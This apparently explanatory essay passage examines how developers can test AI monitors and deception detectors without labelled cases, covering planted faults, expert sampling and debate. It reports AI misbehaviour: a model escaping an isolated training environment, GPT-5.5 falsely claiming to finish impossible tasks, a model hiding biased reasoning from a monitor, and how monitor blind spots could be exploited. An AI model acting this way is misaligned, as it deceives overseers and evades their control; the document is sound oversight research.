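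A live case from September is better evidence, because OpenAI couldn't have prepared for it in the same way. During a training run, a model found a way to reach the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused this kind of training for its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation. But this was another escape from an isolated environment, so it doesn't show that the monitors would detect subtler misbehaviour.

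Replays are still worth doing. OpenAI reported in July that when it improved results on tests based on real incidents, behaviour in actual use also became safer. The software company could run such a replay by testing its monitor on large changes that its engineers approved and that later proved faulty.

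## How can a monitor be tested where no one can label the cases?

A company can replay an old incident only because someone eventually found out what went wrong. In the cases that matter most, people may never find out. If the software company's monitor passes a faulty 30,000-line change, the engineers see the same low score they would see for a sound one, so they have no reason to look further. The monitor could fail like this many times without any sign in the company's records.

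Developers therefore test monitors on cases that resemble the unlabelled ones but have known answers. How much developers learn from these tests depends on where the answers came from.

### Expert review of a random sample

The most direct approach is for the company to pick large changes at random and give a team of senior engineers several weeks to check each one. If they find 300 faulty changes and the monitor had flagged every one, its miss rate could still be above zero. If the miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in 300 independent cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. In general, after no misses in n cases, the miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence (the rule of three). A single miss among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

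The rule holds only for cases like those in the sample. If last year's AI wrote all 300 changes, the limit doesn't apply to this year's AI. If the 300 faults were variations on ten basic ones, the company effectively has closer to ten cases, and the limit is about 26%. The experts also have to recognise the faults, because if they and the monitor overlook the same kind of fault, no example of it will enter the sample.

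Random review also takes a lot of the engineers' time. If one large change in 100 is faulty, they would have to review about 30,000 large changes to find 300 faulty ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes using a lie detector to choose which of a model's answers a trusted expert should check. This is a sensible use of experts' time during training. But experts who review only flagged cases can count the monitor's false alarms but not the bad cases it missed, so OpenAI also reviews a random 5% of unflagged activity.

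### Experts who hold back the answers

In 2021 Cotra, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, proposed a type of experiment called sandwiching. The model's ability falls between that of non-experts, who can't do the task or judge the model's work unaided, and that of experts, who can. The non-experts supervise the model as well as they can, and the experts then judge the result. According to *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), success is measured by the gap between the model's performance under non-expert supervision and its performance under expert supervision.

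*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes an inner loop, in which non-experts keep trying to get reliable work out of a model, and an outer loop, in which researchers revise the method and start again. In the paper's first experiment, people talked to a language model to draw out what it knew and used this to answer two sets of hard questions. The results were imperfect but surprisingly good.

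The software company could have its junior engineers label the changes they understand, train the monitor on those, and test it on changes that only the senior engineers can judge. This would test easy-to-hard generalisation, but only from junior to senior level. The company also needs the monitor to judge changes that the senior engineers can't. That step may be harder, because there are no written examples of judgements that are beyond every expert.

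Researchers can also simulate non-experts. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the AI Security Institute, suggests studying reward models whose human judges see only part of each output. For example, engineers could label a change after seeing only three of its ten files, and the company could compare the monitor's verdicts with labels based on all ten.

Sometimes no expert knows the right answer, but each can rule out a wrong one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from such labels. Suppose a monitor has to say which of four subsystems caused a failure. For each failure, an engineer names one subsystem that was not the cause, choosing at random from the three possibilities. If the monitor's accuracy is a, it will name the ruled-out subsystem with probability (1 − a)/3, so

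a = 1 − 3 × (share of cases where the monitor names the ruled-out subsystem)

If that share is 10%, the monitor's accuracy is 70%. With 300 cases, the estimate could easily be 10 points off, compared with 5 points if the engineers knew the full answers.

The formula works only if the engineers choose at random which wrong answer to rule out. In practice, they may rule out the least plausible subsystem, which the monitor would rarely name. If the monitor never names the ruled-out subsystem, the formula gives an accuracy of 100%, however often the monitor is wrong. The method also can't test a verdict of "sound" or "faulty", because anyone who can rule out one of two answers already knows the correct one.

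### Extrapolating from easier levels

The company could instead sort changes into difficulty levels, measure the monitor's accuracy on the levels its engineers can label, and extrapolate to the rest. Suppose the monitor is 95%, 93% and 90% accurate on levels 1 to 3. The curve 96 − 0.5L − 0.5L², where L is the level, passes through all three points and keeps falling smoothly. But the table also shows an abrupt continuation that fits those points just as well.

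| Level | Measured accuracy | Smooth continuation | Abrupt continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| 3 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | Unknown | 86% | 60% |
| 5 | Unknown | 81% | 50% |
| 6 | Unknown | 75% | 50% |

A monitor that works by solving the problem itself may do well until the problems are too hard for it, then abruptly do little better than guessing. A steady trend in accuracy can also mislead when something other than difficulty changes. For example, Cooney and colleagues found that lie detectors did better on more capable models when the lies were prompted, but most did much worse on lies that came from training.

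Labels also get worse as the cases get harder. Suppose the monitor is still 95% accurate on level 4, but 10% of the engineers' labels there are wrong. If the two make mistakes independently, they will agree in 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of cases. The engineers would think accuracy had fallen to 86%, as the smooth curve predicts, when it was still 95%. The opposite error is more dangerous. A monitor that had learned to copy all the engineers' mistakes would appear 100% accurate when it was really 90% accurate.

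Grouping cases into levels of difficulty is more useful for testing the extrapolation. The engineers could use the monitor's accuracy on levels 1 and 2 to predict its accuracy on level 3, then check the result. If the prediction is wrong, they have good reason not to trust one for level 4, but a correct prediction is only weak evidence that the next will also be correct.

### Planted faults

The engineers can know that a change is faulty without understanding all of it if they added the fault themselves. They could add faults to large changes that have worked well for years and count how many the monitor catches. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests a similar test for research, in which one team would have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers and another team would try to find them with AI help.

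Developers can also get labels by using impossible tasks. If no program can meet a set of requirements, any claim to have met them is false, however complicated the code. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks 29% of the time, so a developer could collect many examples for a monitor to judge.

Planted faults can also give an estimate of how many real ones remain. Suppose the company plants 50 faults and the monitor finds 40 (80%), along with 8 real faults that nobody knew about. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 8/0.8 = 10 real faults and 2 are still hidden. But people can plant only the kinds of fault they think of, so the real ones may be harder to find. If the 8 it found are just 20% of the real faults, there were 40 and 32 are still hidden.

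Planting a fault may also leave surface cues, such as a slight difference in style. The engineers can check for this by using the same method to make harmless edits to other changes and seeing whether the monitor flags them.

### Confidence and abstention

A monitor could instead give an uncertain score, or no verdict, when a case is too hard for it, and the company could send those cases to its experts. This works only if the monitor's confidence falls when its accuracy does. The probes trained on easy cases were overconfident about political opinions, so a monitor's confidence may not fall in this way.

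The engineers can check the monitor's confidence scores on short changes. If the scores are accurate probabilities, about 4 of every 100 changes that score 0.04 should be faulty. They can't count the faulty ones among very large changes, so they can't tell whether a score of 0.04 still means a 4% chance of a fault.

Testers can find some errors without labels by checking the monitor for consistency. Suppose they rewrite each large change so that it looks different but does exactly the same thing, and the monitor gives opposite verdicts on 8% of the pairs. One verdict in each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 4% of all the verdicts are wrong. The true error rate could be higher, because this check misses cases where the monitor passes both versions of a faulty change.

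### Labels that depend on what a model believes

Unlike faults in code, which depend only on the code and its purpose, deception by an AI also depends on what the AI believes and is trying to do. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the labelled examples they need to test deception detectors. They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI systematically tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some result.

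Some apparent deception may just be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets it into the garden. One test is whether it changes tactics when the owner is clearly sceptical. Smith and colleagues discuss a similar case in which researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded bias against some nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe those applicants more critically, which fooled the monitor. It may have been hiding its reasons, or it may have learned to write critically about some people without any plan.

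Role-play is also hard to label. In one benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who knows of a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely said that they were. The benchmark would label this reply dishonest, but the model also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When the researchers asked it who would write prompts like those in the benchmark, it very often guessed an AI researcher.

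A prompt may also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. If they labelled lies by comparing its answers with and without the prompt, its claim to be Qwen would count as a lie, but Gemini may have believed it.

Uncertain labels make test results hard to interpret. If 30 of 100 cases labelled deceptive are really role-play, a perfect detector would flag only the other 70 and seem to have missed 30%. A worse detector that also flagged the role-play would score higher.

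Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. One is to label a case as deceptive only when the model's reasoning trace contains a stated intention to deceive. These labels are fairly reliable, but the test set would leave out cases where the model deceives without writing down its intention, so researchers couldn't use it to check whether a detector catches them.

Researchers could also train model organisms to deceive, but they would still need evidence of what the models believed. Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence that models in seven existing families held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They also point out that showing a model believes something other than what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can verify only model organisms whose lies they can already detect in some setting.

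Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently show that a detector works on strategic deception, though they leave open that detectors trained on simple lies might. A company would want evidence that a detector works on strategic deception before delaying a product because of the detector's score.

A lie-detection researcher gave the best reply, in a comment on the LessWrong post for *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. The commenter agrees that this research is difficult, but argues that we can measure whether a model believes many factual statements. Researchers can therefore look for statements that the model believes are false, without deciding whether it intends to deceive anyone.

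Anthropic took this approach in a study that compared a model's answers with and without pressure to lie. One test used only questions that the model got right in at least 15 of 20 neutral attempts. Each question had two possible answers, so a model that guessed at random on each attempt would pass this check only about 2% of the time.

Smith and colleagues considered testing for known falsehoods and thought it promising, but expected similar trouble with role-play and changing beliefs. The case for such tests is strongest for facts about the world and weakest for a model's own aims. The software company's AI could lie about either, but it would be fairly easy to show that it knew a test had failed and much harder to show that it knew it was trying to weaken the company's security. Anthropic's team was unsure how well a model with a hidden goal understood that goal, so they didn't know what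 score a perfect detector would get.

Lies can also concern matters of judgement. While using AI agents for its own research, the team at EleutherAI saw that an agent could mislead people by how it weighs evidence. It is unclear how a judge less capable than the agent could detect this.

### Research that is hard to judge

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* examines this problem in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. It criticises a plan in which AI agents take over more and more of this research and each generation helps assess whether the next is safe. The paper argues that this plan could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent was trying to sabotage it.

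Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, but there are no such criteria for deciding how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a stronger one. People make systematic errors when they judge work that lacks clear criteria. If developers train an agent to produce research that people approve of, it will tend to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

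Developers could instead train the agent on a related task that people can check, and rely on the skill transferring. Suppose they want it to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests whose results are known. But if those tests don't measure honesty, an agent could predict their results perfectly and still design a bad experiment. Nobody could measure the transfer directly either, because that would mean judging the experiments the agent designs, which people can't check.

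In most sciences, later results expose earlier mistakes. Physicists long believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the AI Security Institute, argues that alignment researchers may not be able to get this kind of feedback safely. A software company can learn from a fault that appears after release if the damage is limited, but a developer that wrongly judged a very dangerous AI to be safe might not get a chance to correct the mistake.

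This is a strong argument that success on checkable tasks isn't enough to establish success on tasks that can't be checked, but it doesn't show that transfer will usually fail. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes testing transfer on research projects that finished after a model's training data ends, so that the experimenters have the results but the training data doesn't include them.

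### Breaking a hard judgement into parts

If people can't judge a whole piece of work, they may be able to judge its parts. In debate, for example, two AIs argue for opposite conclusions, and a person might only have to judge the one step that decides the debate. This approach relies less on generalisation, because people judge the parts themselves. Developers could use it to produce training labels for hard tasks, or only to check whether an agent trained on easier tasks has generalised.

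*Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that when a task is broken into parts, some of the parts will still require difficult judgements, such as how relevant an experiment is to the safety of the next AI. Breaking up the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true of alignment research.

The other problem is combining the results from each part of a task. Suppose ten studies each suggest that an AI is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if they all depend on the same assumption about how models work, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 10%. According to the paper, existing methods for breaking up tasks don't handle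 this kind of dependence well.

Splitting up code has similar problems. The engineers could divide the 30,000-line change into 600 pieces of 50 lines each. Even if each verdict independently had a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all 600 were right would be only 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55%. A fault in how two pieces interact might also not appear in either piece alone.

### Monitors that improve along with the models

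*Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues more optimistically that much of alignment research is ordinary empirical science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because people often have little way to check it beyond thinking it through. But if AI agents could do the empirical work, they could help to test and improve methods for conceptual research.

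Similarly, the first monitors may not need to handle the hardest cases, as long as they are good enough to help build better monitors for slightly more capable models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* criticises a plan that relies on the same hope, that each step will be small enough for the current generation to manage.

Even an unreliable monitor can be useful against an AI that misbehaves repeatedly. If the monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt, its chance of missing five in a row is about 3%. Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors could plausibly contribute to a wider set of checks, although they consider high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs well out of reach for current methods. But a monitor's misses may not be independent. If it always catches half of the possible kinds of attack and never catches the other half, an AI that uses only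 the second half could keep misbehaving indefinitely without being caught.

Mistakes could also build up over generations. If each safety assessment has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60%. A later monitor might find what an earlier one missed, but it may have the same blind spots if it learns from the earlier one's labels, or if its builders relied on an AI that the earlier monitor wrongly passed.

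The software company could look for signs of this by running each new monitor on large changes that the previous one passed. If the new monitor finds faults and the engineers can confirm them, it is correcting at least some of the previous one's mistakes. If it finds none, either the previous monitor missed very little or both monitors miss the same faults. The engineers would need planted faults or expert review to find out which.
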